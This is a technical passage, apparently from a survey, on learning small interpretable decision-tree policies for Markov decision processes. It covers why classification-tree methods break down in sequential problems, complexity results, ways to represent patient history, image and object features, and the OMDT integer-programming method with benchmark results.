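Methods for finding optimal classification trees assume a fixed training set of independent samples, as Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, point out. When CORELS compares two rule lists, both face the same records, and each record counts equally. Two policies for an MDP may face quite different states. The expected return makes this visible when one writes it as a sum over states and actions:

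$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s}\sum_{a}x^{\pi}_{s,a}\,r(s,a)$$

Here $x^{\pi}_{s,a}$ measures how often the policy π takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The corresponding weights in classification come from the dataset, but in an MDP they come from the policy the analyst is still trying to choose. For example, if a policy runs the machine in Start, its rule for Worn determines whether the return is 4 or −1. The same rule has no effect on the return if the policy repairs the machine in Start, because the machine then never reaches Worn.

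Vos and Verwer found that trees trained by imitation wasted leaves on states they would never reach. This matters most when the model has to be small, because a tree with eight leaves that uses three on such states has only five left for the states it does reach.

It also limits the use of old records, which describe the states that earlier decision-makers reached. *Interpretable Optimal Stopping* (Ciocan and Mišić, 2018) studies problems in which the only choice is when to stop, such as when a transplant patient should accept an organ. Its method needs complete histories, but a real record usually ends when the patient accepts an organ, so it does not show which offers would have come next. Ciocan and Mišić suggest fitting a model of the process to such records and simulating the missing part, but the quality of the policy then depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

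An analyst who works backwards from the last step, as the Bellman equation allows, knows which rules will follow but not which states the earlier rules will produce. Grand-Clément and colleagues faced this problem in their algorithm, which builds one tree per step from last to first. They gave every state at a step equal weight, although some states would be far more common than others.

### Each rule's value depends on the other rules

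The CORELS bound assumes that later rules cannot change a prefix's errors, which is false for a rule list that sets insulin doses. Suppose the first rule is "if glucose is below 6, give no insulin", and later rules set the doses for higher readings. In a fixed table of records, the first rule captures the same cases whatever rules follow. When the list is used to treat patients, however, larger doses in the later rules send more patients below 6. The harm under the first rule is therefore unknown until the list is complete, so the prefix's score on old records no longer limits what the whole list can achieve.

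A search can use other bounds. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013) describes a search that fills in a policy one choice at a time. At each stage, it calculates the return the policy could achieve if its unfinished parts could respond to the full state of the problem. No permitted way of completing the policy can exceed this figure, so the search drops the branch if the figure is below the return of a policy it has already found. CORELS prunes on the same principle, but it computes its bounds by counting errors in a table, whereas this search must solve Bellman equations for each bound. Computing time rises quickly with the size of the policy, though the method copes well with large numbers of states.

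Trees have the same difficulty at their leaves. A classification tree is trivial to label once its tests are fixed, because each leaf predicts the most common outcome among its own cases, regardless of the other leaves. Ciocan and Mišić show why this fails for stopping problems. Suppose a transplant tree has one leaf for fair organs and another for excellent ones, and a patient will be offered a fair organ first and an excellent one a month later. The leaf for fair organs should decline the first offer if the tree accepts excellent organs, and accept it otherwise. The first decision also determines whether the other leaf is used, since a patient who accepts the fair organ never reaches it.

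### A small policy treats different states alike

An unrestricted policy can assign each state's action independently, so the Bellman equation can optimize the states one at a time. A decision tree must assign the same action to every state that reaches the same leaf, so choosing the best action for each state separately may produce a policy that no permitted tree can represent.

Suppose the factory's tree may contain only one test, "has the machine just come back from repair?" The test picks out Good but cannot tell Start from Worn. Two deterministic policies remain:

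- Running the machine in both Start and Worn earns 3 − 4 = −1.
- Repairing it in both earns −2 + 5 = 3, since the machine is in Good at the second step.

Each of these policies agrees with the unrestricted optimal policy in exactly one of the two states. Counting matches therefore ranks them equally, although one loses money and the other earns three quarters of the maximum. Two classifiers with the same number of errors are equally accurate by definition, but how much a policy's mismatch reduces its earnings depends on which states follow.

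This is an unusual kind of partial observability. The size limit hides the difference between the two states, as a missing sensor would, even though the factory could measure the machine's condition. Researchers describe such problems as partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the policy receives an observation instead of the full state. For a tree with fixed tests, the observation is the leaf that the state falls into.

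Some familiar facts about MDPs stop being true under these conditions. A fully observable MDP always has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it meets the same state. In the factory, however, chance helps. If the policy runs the machine with probability $p$ whenever it cannot tell Start from Worn, its expected return is

$$p\,\bigl(3-4p+(1-p)\bigr)+3(1-p)=3+p-5p^{2}$$

This is highest when $p$ is 0.1, where the policy earns 3.05. The gain over always repairing is tiny, and a rule that required hospital staff to choose between actions at random would be hard to defend. Researchers disagree about how much randomness helps in general. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites several studies in which random policies did better than deterministic ones, but it also cites a 2023 study by Cohen and Parmentier whose results cast doubt on how general the finding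 is.

Memory helps more. If the policy can record whether it is on its first or second step, it can run the machine first and repair it second, which earns the full 4. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal tree policy that is deterministic, but that it may have to depend on the patient's history as well as the present state. In several problems in *My Brain is Full* (2013), policies with a small memory did significantly better than the best policy without one. However, memory makes a policy longer, since the reader has to follow what the policy stores as well as what it does. Dynamic treatment regimes avoid part of the problem because they have a separate rule for each decision point, so the action can differ between a patient's first and second visits.

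Even the best policy without memory can be useless. In one example, an agent has to find its way to a printer in an office building, and any deterministic policy that responds only to what the agent currently sees takes an infinite number of steps on average (Kaelbling, 1996).

Grand-Clément and colleagues also show that the best tree can depend on which states patients start in. An unrestricted optimal policy is optimal from every starting state, so it can be found without knowing who will arrive. But a tree assigns the same action to every state in a leaf, and the best action for the leaf depends on the mix of patients who reach it. A triage tree that is optimal for one hospital may therefore be suboptimal for another whose patients arrive sicker, even if the disease progresses the same way in both.

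### How hard the search is

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance of it would also solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems. Nobody has found such a method, and few expect one. The best-known result of this kind for restricted policies is that finding the best memoryless policy for a POMDP, one that chooses each action from the current observation alone, is NP-hard. Meuleau and colleagues credit Michael Littman with proving this in 1994, while *My Brain is Full* credits a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. Meuleau and colleagues extend the result to deterministic policy graphs, which are flowcharts with a fixed number of boxes in which each new observation leads to the next box. Allowing random choices does not remove the difficulty, according to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021),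 which cites a 2012 proof by Vlassis and colleagues.

Finding the best classification tree is also NP-hard, by a proof from 1976, and exact searches still solve many problems of moderate size, so these results alone do not separate sequences from single decisions. The difference is that, when the tests are fixed, choosing the leaf actions is easy with one step but NP-hard with several. Ciocan and Mišić prove this hardness even when the only actions are stop and go. They prove the same result for choosing only the features to test, and for choosing only the cut-offs.

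Requiring a smaller policy makes the computation harder for a fully observable MDP, because standard algorithms find the unrestricted optimal policy efficiently. For a POMDP, limiting the policy's memory makes the computation easier. Finding the best unrestricted policy is PSPACE-complete over a finite number of steps, which is believed to be harder than NP, and over an infinite number no algorithm can solve every instance. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) show in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* that it is NP-complete to decide whether policies with a small fixed memory can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This means that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. With unlimited memory, the same problem is undecidable.

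These are all worst-case results, and small policies avoid some of the worst cases. A stopping tree with eight leaves has only 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of leaf actions, and a computer can try all of them on the recorded histories. Ciocan and Mišić note that the problem becomes tractable whenever the number of leaves is fixed. The search for good tests is still large enough that *SPOT* (2025), which presents a branch-and-bound method for tree policies, describes the computational bottlenecks as critical. For memoryless policies in general, *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* reports that one integer-programming method came within 20% of the optimal value on 60% of a large set of test problems, but someone with a new problem does not know in advance whether the method will do that well on it.

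Faster computers would not help if no good short policy existed. Ciocan and Mišić prove that, under mild conditions, a deep enough tree comes arbitrarily close to the optimal stopping policy, but the tree may be far too deep for anyone to read. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) proves that even when an MDP has a compact description, such as a few features and rules for how each one changes, the optimal policy cannot always be written in space polynomial in the size of that description. This limit is separate from the difficulty of finding the policy, since some problems that no algorithm can solve have one-bit answers. The Rashomon-set argument does not show that a good short policy exists, because it concerns predictions on a fixed set of cases.

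### What Rudin and colleagues asked in 2021

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues reported a gap in deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network as the policy, often on raw inputs such as camera images. They wrote that most progress had been in post-hoc explanations of these networks.

Some readable policies exist, but each has a narrow range. One family of methods represents the policy as a tree over logical statements, such as "block 1 is on block 2" in a block-stacking puzzle, but someone must supply the statements. Another approach, by Verma and colleagues in 2018, writes the policy as a short program in a readable language. The programs also worked in new environments, but they performed slightly worse than the neural networks they were meant to explain. They covered only deterministic policies and could not work from images without a further component to extract logical relations.

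The first open question on their list is "What constraints would lead to an accurate interpretable policy?" They recommended sparsity for tables of features but had no equivalent general recommendation for policies. The factory example suggests that limiting size alone is a poor answer. A tree with one test earns 3 if the test asks about recent repairs and 4 if it asks whether this is the first step, so the same limit can be harmless or harmful depending on the features available.

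Rudin and colleagues' remark that they knew of no general, well-performing method concerns problems that call for neural networks. It does not address whether a small tree can be a good policy for a small MDP, and they expected that researchers could adapt exact searches for classification trees to build policy trees. Vos and Verwer later found trees that performed nearly as well as the best unrestricted policy in several small environments with known dynamics.

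### Datasets and separate research fields

Technical obstacles may not fully explain the shortage of readable policies. Rudin and colleagues observe that most comparisons of algorithms use static datasets. Anyone can download the Broward County records and test a new rule list on them in an afternoon, but a reinforcement-learning agent has to collect its own data by acting, which requires a simulator or a setting where mistakes are tolerable.

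In medicine such settings are rare. Grand-Clément and colleagues write that interpretable machine learning in health care has made the most progress on single decisions, and that most medical uses of trees are static predictions such as diagnoses. Medicine has some readable policies for sequences, but experts wrote them by hand. New York State's 2015 guidelines for rationing ventilators amount to small trees, with decisions when a patient first needs a ventilator and again after 48 and 120 hours. Twenty-six American states have guidelines for scarce resources. According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, nobody had used these guidelines in practice, and a trial that rationed ventilators to test them would be unethical. Their performance was therefore unknown, and researchers had no outcomes they could use to fit better guidelines directly.

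The division between research fields probably also played a part, though the evidence for this is weaker. Vos and Verwer present their 2023 method as a first step towards connecting work on optimal decision trees with work on reinforcement learning. Five years earlier, Ciocan and Mišić wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied how to learn a tree policy directly for stopping problems or for MDPs in general. That claim was too strong, since Vos and Verwer cite a tree-policy method from 2015 and the logical trees that Rudin and colleagues describe go back to 1998. Researchers who introduce a method also have a reason to stress the gap it fills. According to Vos and Verwer, the earlier work did not guarantee that the tree it produced was the best one of its size.

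## Choosing inputs that readable rules can use

A short decision tree is easy to follow only if the reader knows what its tests measure. For a one-shot decision, the builder usually starts from a table whose columns already have names. In a sequential problem, the builder must also decide how much of the past to include in each row. If the agent sees a screen or a camera image, the input may have no named columns.

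### Raw measurements and engineered features

Raw measurements are the easiest inputs to check, because anyone can compare them with the instrument. However, a tree usually compares one measurement with one threshold, and many decisions depend on how two measurements compare. In the Atari game Skiing, the player steers a skier through gates, so it matters whether the skier is left of the next gate. Suppose the skier and the gate can each be in one of eight columns. A tree that tests one position at a time needs 15 leaves to always answer correctly, because each leaf covers a rectangle of position pairs and the boundary runs along the diagonal. If the builder adds the difference between the two positions as a feature, two leaves are enough.

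That difference is an engineered feature, a quantity someone calculates from raw measurements because they expect it to matter. In insulin dosing, the change in glucose over the past hour is another, since a reading of 6 calls for a different dose when glucose is falling than when it is rising. The builder has to think of such features in advance, and adding every plausible one soon makes an exact search infeasible. A feature that combines many readings can also make the tree simpler but be hard to understand itself.

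Any feature must also be available when the decision is made. Clinical records have many gaps, and analysts often fill them with the patient's last valid reading, so a "current" value in a rule may come from an earlier visit. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) also presents models that learn to avoid missing values, and reports that they match ordinary models while relying very little on missing values.

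### Relations between objects

Some problems are easier to describe through relations than through measurements. In a block-stacking puzzle with five blocks, there are 20 statements of the form "block 1 is on block 2". With 20 blocks there are 380, and a tree that tests them individually has to grow as blocks are added. A relational rule uses variables instead of naming particular blocks, so it stays the same length however many blocks there are. An example is "if any block is on a block that has to move, put the upper block on the table".

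Relations can also simplify medical rules. A rule can check in a single test whether the proposed drug belongs to the same class as one that has already failed, but it would need many tests if the data were a table with one column per drug.

Relational rules are limited by the relations their designer supplies. In a block-stacking task, for example, "on" relates a block only to the one directly beneath it. Without "above", a rule about everything piled on a given block needs a separate test for each possible height. Relational rules also need a list of objects to start from, which a camera doesn't provide.

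### Why the latest observation may not be enough

Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, constructed a policy that no rule based on the latest observation can reproduce. They simulated 1,000 patients who took a diagnostic test at each of nine visits. The simulated doctor treated anyone who had tested positive at any of the last three visits, on the assumption that treatment should continue for a while after symptoms end. A patient who tests positive once and negative from then on would have this record:

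| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Doctor's action | treat | treat | treat | do not treat |
| Previous action | none | treat | treat | treat |
| Positive results so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visits since last positive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The latest result is negative at visits 2, 3 and 4, but the doctor stops treatment only at visit 4. This is partial observability, as in the factory example, where the tree could not tell two states apart. Adding the previous action or a running count of positive results does not separate visit 3 from visit 4. Adding the number of visits since the last positive result does, and it reduces the whole policy to one test: treat if that number is 2 or less.

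A model builder who doesn't know the doctor's rule has to guess which summary of a patient's history will work. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the options with a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Over five yearly visits, the patient's disease-activity index was 4.7, 10.5, 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1, and they had cancer at visits 2 and 3.

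- The latest visit shows an index of 9.1 and no cancer.
- A window of the last three visits includes the cancer but misses the peak of 10.5. At a patient's first visits, the window also has empty places that the builder must fill somehow.
- The maximum over all visits keeps both the peak and the cancer, but not when they occurred.
- A running total of the index gives 39.9. A patient with a milder index of 5 would reach about the same total after eight visits, so the total mixes severity with time.

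### Letting the tree learn its own memory

POETREE, short for Policy Extraction through decision Trees, learns what to remember instead of relying on a summary that someone chose. Its trees are soft, which means that each test gives a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

$$p=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_i u_i h_i+\sum_j w_j z_j\Bigr)$$

Here the $z_j$ are the latest observations, the $h_i$ are numbers carried over from earlier visits, and σ turns any total into a probability. Training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $u_i$ and $w_j$. Each leaf holds the probabilities of the possible actions, a prediction of the patient's next observations, and new values for the $h_i$, which the same tree uses at the next visit.

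A person can't easily read a test that mixes every feature, so Pace and colleagues simplify the tree before printing it. They add the memory's contribution to the constant, which gives $b'$, and keep only the observation with the largest weight. If that weight is positive, the test becomes

$$z_{\max}>-\frac{b'}{w_{\max}}$$

Suppose a test has a weight of 2 on a dementia score and a constant of −3. If the model's memory contributes +1 for one patient, the threshold is 1, and if it contributes −1 for another, the threshold is 2. A score of 1.5 sends the two patients down different branches. Their doctor can read both thresholds but can't see why they differ, because the memory consists of unnamed numbers (eight in the Alzheimer's model). Pace and colleagues accept that the memory may not be interpretable. They found that cutting it to a single number reduced accuracy by less than 5%. That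 would make the memory easier to plot, but the number would still be unnamed.

POETREE learned to imitate doctors from two sets of real records. The Alzheimer's data covered 1,625 patients, and the model predicted whether the doctor would order a brain scan at each visit, given a dementia rating and the previous scan's result. POETREE had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.53 for a tree that used only the latest observations and 0.59 for a recurrent neural network, which, like POETREE, carries a learned memory from step to step. For antibiotic prescriptions to 4,222 intensive-care patients, the AUCs were 0.68 for POETREE, 0.50 for the plain tree and 0.67 for the neural network. Five doctors rated how well they could understand each model for the Alzheimer's task, giving POETREE 8.3 out of 10, the plain tree 9.3 and the neural network 0.3.

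The soft tree, which combines features in every test, had an AUC of 0.62. When it was simplified to one feature per test, the form a doctor would read, its AUC was 0.59, the same as the neural network's. On the antibiotic data, the same simplification lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 75.9%.

### Last value, running count or learned memory

The plain tree in that comparison received no history at all, so the result does not show whether POETREE gained from its learned memory or simply from having some history. Matsson and colleagues tested this by giving ordinary trees simple summaries of the past. Their four datasets covered brain scans for 1,605 people in the same Alzheimer's database, drug choices for 4,391 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and intensive care for 20,932 patients with sepsis and 7,977 with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The running totals in the table add up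 past observations and count past actions. The figures are average AUCs for predicting what the doctor did next:

| Model and input | Alzheimer's | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, latest observations | 0.539 | 0.588 | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| Tree, last action | 0.538 | 0.947 | 0.906 | 0.950 |
| Tree, latest observations and last action | 0.543 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| Tree, running totals | 0.649 | 0.920 | 0.852 | 0.893 |
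| Tree, all of these inputs | 0.650 | 0.965 | 0.923 | 0.967 |
| POETREE's recurrent tree | 0.628 | 0.900 | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| Prototype network | 0.667 | 0.962 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.680 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.965 |

An ordinary tree given the latest observations, the last action and running totals did better than POETREE's recurrent tree on all four datasets. Adding one or two earlier visits in full changed the ordinary tree's AUC by at most 0.004. These results suggest that POETREE's earlier advantage over the plain tree came mostly from its access to history.

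These results don't show that learned memory is useless. The prototype network, which compares a patient's history with a few typical ones, beat the best-informed tree on Alzheimer's and sepsis, though not on arthritis or COPD. Training may also explain some of POETREE's deficit. Pace and colleagues describe the optimisation as unreliable, with some runs never improving, and Matsson and colleagues tried only five random settings per model for each split of the data. Still, there is good reason to start with named summaries when building a readable policy, since they reduced accuracy only slightly here and a doctor can check them against the chart.

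The last action predicts well in three of the datasets largely because doctors tend to continue treatments. In the sepsis data, it predicted poorly early in a patient's stay. When Matsson and colleagues grouped the sepsis patients by how fast their condition was changing, a regression that used only the last action had an AUC about 10% below the prototype network's for the fastest-changing groups and about 7% below it for steadier ones. Adding the latest observations and running totals to the regression reduced the gap to about 3% in every group they compared.

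Relying on the last action becomes riskier if the model starts choosing treatments. The last action is then the model's own, so the model can repeat a wrong first choice at every later step. AUCs computed from doctors' records can't reveal this, because a doctor made the previous choice in those records. They also measure agreement with doctors, not whether patients got better.

A tree may need to be large even when its inputs are good summaries. In the arthritis data, a tree needed around 30 leaves to predict changes of therapy nearly optimally. A doctor could follow one patient's path through it, but Matsson and colleagues doubt that people could grasp the whole tree.

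### Features from a neural network

Images make the problem harder because a single pixel means little by itself. One approach uses a neural network to compress the image into a few numbers, then fits a decision tree to them. SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, was designed for tasks that don't need this step, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the features are named quantities like the pole's angle. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature shifts a policy's output, averaged over the possible combinations of other features.

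Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner. Their network turns four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 numbers. They calculate Shapley values for the states that a trained policy visits and sort these states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they pick a state near the boundary and label it with the action the trained policy would take there. This gives 36 training points for the nine actions of MsPacman and 153 for the 18 actions of RoadRunner. One path through the resulting MsPacman tree amounts to this rule:

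```
IF feature 12 is at most 14173.283
   AND feature 4 is at most 2304.729
   AND feature 2 is at most 6694.608, take action 7
```

A person with the 16 numbers could apply this rule in seconds, so the path is simulatable in Lipton's sense. But it is not decomposable, because nobody knows whether feature 12 tracks a ghost, a pellet or both. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning.

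In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) replaced the few boundary points with every state that the trained policy visited over 1,000 episodes. In MsPacman, the new trees earned almost exactly the same return as the neural networks they copied when those networks were trained with DQN or PPO, two standard algorithms. In RoadRunner, they earned 98.9% of the DQN network's return and 102.7% of the PPO network's. A third algorithm, A2C, produced networks that repeated a single action throughout each game, so copying them was trivial.

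Qian and colleagues print trees pruned to a depth of three, but these returns come from the full, unpruned trees. The results therefore don't show how well a tree small enough to read would play. Even the full trees depend on the neural network to calculate their 16 inputs, so a reader can't trace a bad move back to something the network misread on the screen.

Qian and colleagues also asked a language model to explain a path through the tree in terms of the game. For one state, its explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This only restates the path, because the tree contained no information about what the numbered features and action meant in the game.

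ReShap also produced trees for LunarLander, a simulation whose eight features are physical quantities such as height, speed and tilt. One path in these trees fires the main engine when the craft is falling faster than a set speed and its rotation is below a threshold. An engineer could question or test that rule. The trees kept only 81.8% of the PPO network's return and 45.6% of the DQN network's. These results show that named features don't guarantee a good policy, though the games differ too much to conclude that such features hurt performance.

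### Named objects from a vision-language model

In games, rules can use a list of objects with their positions and speeds instead of unnamed features. People have usually written these lists by hand for each game. An earlier attempt to extract them from Atari instruction manuals produced noisy and inconsistent features. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, which produces them with a vision-language model, a model that can interpret pictures and write text or code about them.

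The vision-language model receives a short description of the game and some sample screens, and proposes features that should matter for decisions. For Skiing, these include the positions of the next gate's two poles, the nearest tree and the skier. It also marks features that need more than one frame, such as the skier's sideways speed, because a still picture doesn't show which way the skier is moving. Separate software outlines the objects on each screen, and the vision-language model writes code to calculate the features from the outlines. Running these steps throughout training would be too slow, so a small neural network learns to estimate the features directly from the image. A tree policy then trains on the estimates, using one feature in each test.

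iTRACE still relies on a neural network to read the screen, as ReShap does, but a person can check its estimates. If the network puts the left pole in the wrong place, anyone can see the mistake by looking at the picture, whereas nothing in the picture tells them what feature 13 should be. The outlines are there for a similar reason, since vision-language models sometimes report things that are not in an image. The process isn't fully automatic, because the researchers adapted the code for features that span several frames by hand.

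According to the paper, iTRACE's trees matched neural networks that learned directly from images and outperformed a neural network that received the same named features as the trees. The first result is more useful for choosing inputs because it suggests the named features left out little that mattered in those games. The second probably reflects how well each model trained, since the trees and that network had the same information.

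### Agents that read text and use tools

An agent that reads free text and calls software tools lacks even a screen of objects for rules to name. Qian and colleagues suggest extending their method to language models by treating the user's prompt as the observation and each output token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, but they leave this for future work. The extension is difficult because a prompt has no fixed set of columns, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A rule that tests for the word "delete" would treat "delete the old files" and "do not delete the old files" alike. Each tool call also returns more text, such as a web page or an error message, which the next decision has to take into account.

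A builder could write a clear rule using a feature such as "the user has approved this deletion". Another model would then have to determine from the conversation whether the feature was true, so the rule would be only as reliable as that model's output.

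## Finding the best small policy when the dynamics are known

Someone who knows a problem's transition probabilities and rewards can calculate any policy's expected return, and so can search for the best small policy. For a few problems, researchers have already proved what form that policy takes.

### Problems with a simple optimal policy

A shop that sells one product checks its stock each morning and may order more. Items cost money to buy and store, empty shelves lose sales, and every order carries a fixed charge, such as a delivery fee, however many items it contains. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best policy has this form:

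```
IF stock is at or below s, order enough to bring it up to S
ELSE order nothing
```

To see where this (s, S) rule comes from, let $G(y)$ be the expected cost, from today onwards, of starting the day with $y$ items, including their purchase price. Let $K$ be the fixed charge, and let $S$ be the stock level at which $G$ is lowest. A shop with $x$ items, fewer than $S$, should order if

$$G(x)>K+G(S)$$

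Suppose $K$ is 10 and $G$ is 45, 33, 25, 22 and 24 at stock levels of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Then $S$ is 20, and ordering is worthwhile whenever $G$ exceeds 32. The shop should order 10 more items when it has 10 and wait when it has 15, so $s$ is 10 if stock comes in multiples of five.

The hard part is showing that one cut-off is enough, which Scarf proved for a single product whose demand on one day does not affect demand on the next. Fixed charges on future orders can make $G$ rise and fall several times, but never by enough that the shop would do best to order at 10 items, wait at 12 and order again at 14. If several products share a delivery charge, separate (s, S) rules may no longer be optimal.

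Vos and Verwer include a similar shop among their test problems. It holds up to 100 items and has about 15 customers a day. A tree with a single test scores 0.99 on a scale where 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the return of the unrestricted optimal policy. The 0.01 shortfall may come from the list of actions. Each leaf must prescribe a fixed quantity, such as "buy 30", so the tree can't represent "order up to S". If the list had included "top up to 40", a tree with one test could have represented an (s, S) rule exactly.

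Some queues also have a short optimal policy, the cμ-rule, which multiplies each customer's waiting cost per hour by their service rate and serves the customer with the highest product first. If one customer's wait costs 6 an hour and their service takes two hours, the product is 3. If another's wait costs 4 an hour and their service takes one hour, the product is 4, so the second customer goes first. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that work on such rules typically assumes that patients' health doesn't change or that there are only a few classes of patient. A hospital whose patients get better or worse from day to day therefore has to search for a policy.

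### Compressing an optimal policy or searching for a small one

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a small maze in which each move has a 10% chance of taking a robot into the wrong neighbouring cell. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that reproduces it has depth 4. A tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps on average. It chooses poor actions in a staircase-shaped corner, but this rarely matters because it steers the robot away from that corner and the robot seldom enters it.

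Compressing the optimal policy would not produce the second tree, because that tree is a different policy. Compression can also miss a small tree that is optimal, because a problem can have many optimal policies and a standard solver returns just one. In experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal policies that fit in a tree of depth 2, although the optimal policy from a standard solver did not fit in a tree of depth 5.

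### How OMDT works

Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), formulates the whole search as one optimisation problem. The builder supplies the transition probabilities, rewards, starting probabilities and discount factor, and fixes the shape of the tree, such as three levels of tests and eight leaves. A solver searches for the tests and leaf actions with the highest expected return.

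The method starts from a standard way of solving an MDP without a tree. Its unknowns are the discounted frequencies $x_{s,a}$ with which the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The solver maximises the return, $\sum_{s}\sum_{a}x_{s,a}\,r(s,a)$, while satisfying one equation for every state:

$$\sum_{a}x_{s,a}=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_{a}P(s\mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The equation requires the number of times the policy acts in a state to equal the number of times it starts there plus the discounted number of times it arrives. Without this constraint, the solver could count the rewards of a good state without choosing actions that lead there.

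This is a linear program, because it only adds up multiples of the unknowns, and solvers handle such problems efficiently. It is called the dual program. In its counterpart, the primal program, the unknowns are the values of states. Vos and Verwer use the dual because its unknowns show which actions the policy takes, so further constraints can restrict those actions.

Those constraints describe the tree with variables that can only be 0 or 1. For each test $m$, the variable $b_{m,j,k}$ is 1 if the test compares feature $j$ with its $k$-th possible threshold. The variables for one test must add up to 1, so the solver has to choose a single feature and threshold. Before the search begins, a program works out $\text{side}(s,j,k)$, which is 1 if state $s$ lies above the threshold and 0 if not. The direction that state $s$ takes at test $m$ is then

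$$d_{s,m}=\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\text{side}(s,j,k)\,b_{m,j,k}$$

with 0 for left and 1 for right. Only the chosen threshold contributes to the sum. For the leaves, $c_{t,a}$ is 1 if leaf $t$ chooses action $a$, and each leaf must choose exactly one action.

The solver also needs to know which action the finished tree takes in each state. Let $\pi_{s,a}$ be 1 if the tree takes action $a$ in state $s$, with one action per state. For every state, action and leaf, OMDT has a constraint that amounts to

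$$c_{t,a}-e_{s,t}\ \le\ \pi_{s,a}$$

Here $e_{s,t}$ is the number of wrong turns, meaning tests above leaf $t$ at which state $s$ leaves the path to that leaf. The directions $d_{s,m}$ determine this number. A state that reaches the leaf has made no wrong turns, so if the leaf chooses action $a$, the left-hand side is 1 − 0 = 1 and $\pi_{s,a}$ must be 1. A single wrong turn lowers the left-hand side to 1 − 1 = 0, so the constraint no longer restricts $\pi_{s,a}$.

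The last constraint ties the frequencies to the tree:

$$x_{s,a}\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\pi_{s,a}$$

If the tree does not take action $a$ in state $s$, the right-hand side is 0 and so is the frequency. If it does, the limit is too high to have any effect, because the frequency cannot exceed $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, its value when a policy repeats one action in one state forever. This maximum is 100 when γ is 0.99.

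In the factory example, with the frequencies alone, the policy can run the machine in Start and send it for repair in Worn, for a return of 4. A tree that can only test whether the machine has just come back from repair puts both states in one leaf. If that leaf's action is to run the machine, the last constraint sets the frequency of repair to 0 in both states, and the return is −1. If the leaf's action is repair, the return is 3, so the solver selects repair.

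Like RiskSLIM, OMDT uses integer programming. If stopped early, the solver still returns the best tree it has found and an upper bound on how well any tree of that size could perform. If the tree's performance equals that bound, the tree is provably optimal.

### What OMDT found on 13 problems

Vos and Verwer tested OMDT on 13 MDPs with between 16 and 2,424 states, allowing trees of depth 3 and two hours on one processor core. The trees came close to the unrestricted optimal policy on eight problems, scoring 0.92 or more, and the solver proved its tree optimal on seven. On the other five problems the scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.70. These results for six of the problems show how the score changed with depth:

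| Problem | States | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 101 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Tiger chasing antelope | 626 | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −0.06 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

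The number of states is a poor predictor of how large a tree must be. The traffic problem has more than twice as many states as the largest frozen lake, where the player crosses slippery ice and tries to avoid holes, but a tree of depth 2 nearly solves it. In 3D navigation, a robot crosses a cube of 125 cells, each with its own chance of making the robot disappear. Trees of depth 1 and 2 are almost useless there, while one of depth 3 loses no performance. Someone who tried only depths 1 and 2 would wrongly conclude that the problem needs a policy too large to read.

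For the same problem, Vos and Verwer also ran dtControl, a program that copies a given policy exactly into a tree. Its copy of the optimal policy had 68 tests and OMDT's tree had seven, but both earned the same return. Part of the difference may come from how they used dtControl, because the 68 tests may include many for cells that the robot never enters. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that dtControl's trees were sometimes five to ten times smaller when they first deleted the states that the policy never reaches.

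One of the eight successes, on a problem called XOR, is weak evidence about sequential decision-making. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, then moves to a random state regardless of its answer, so the problem is a series of one-shot decisions written as an MDP. The other seven problems are sequential, though most are games or grid worlds.

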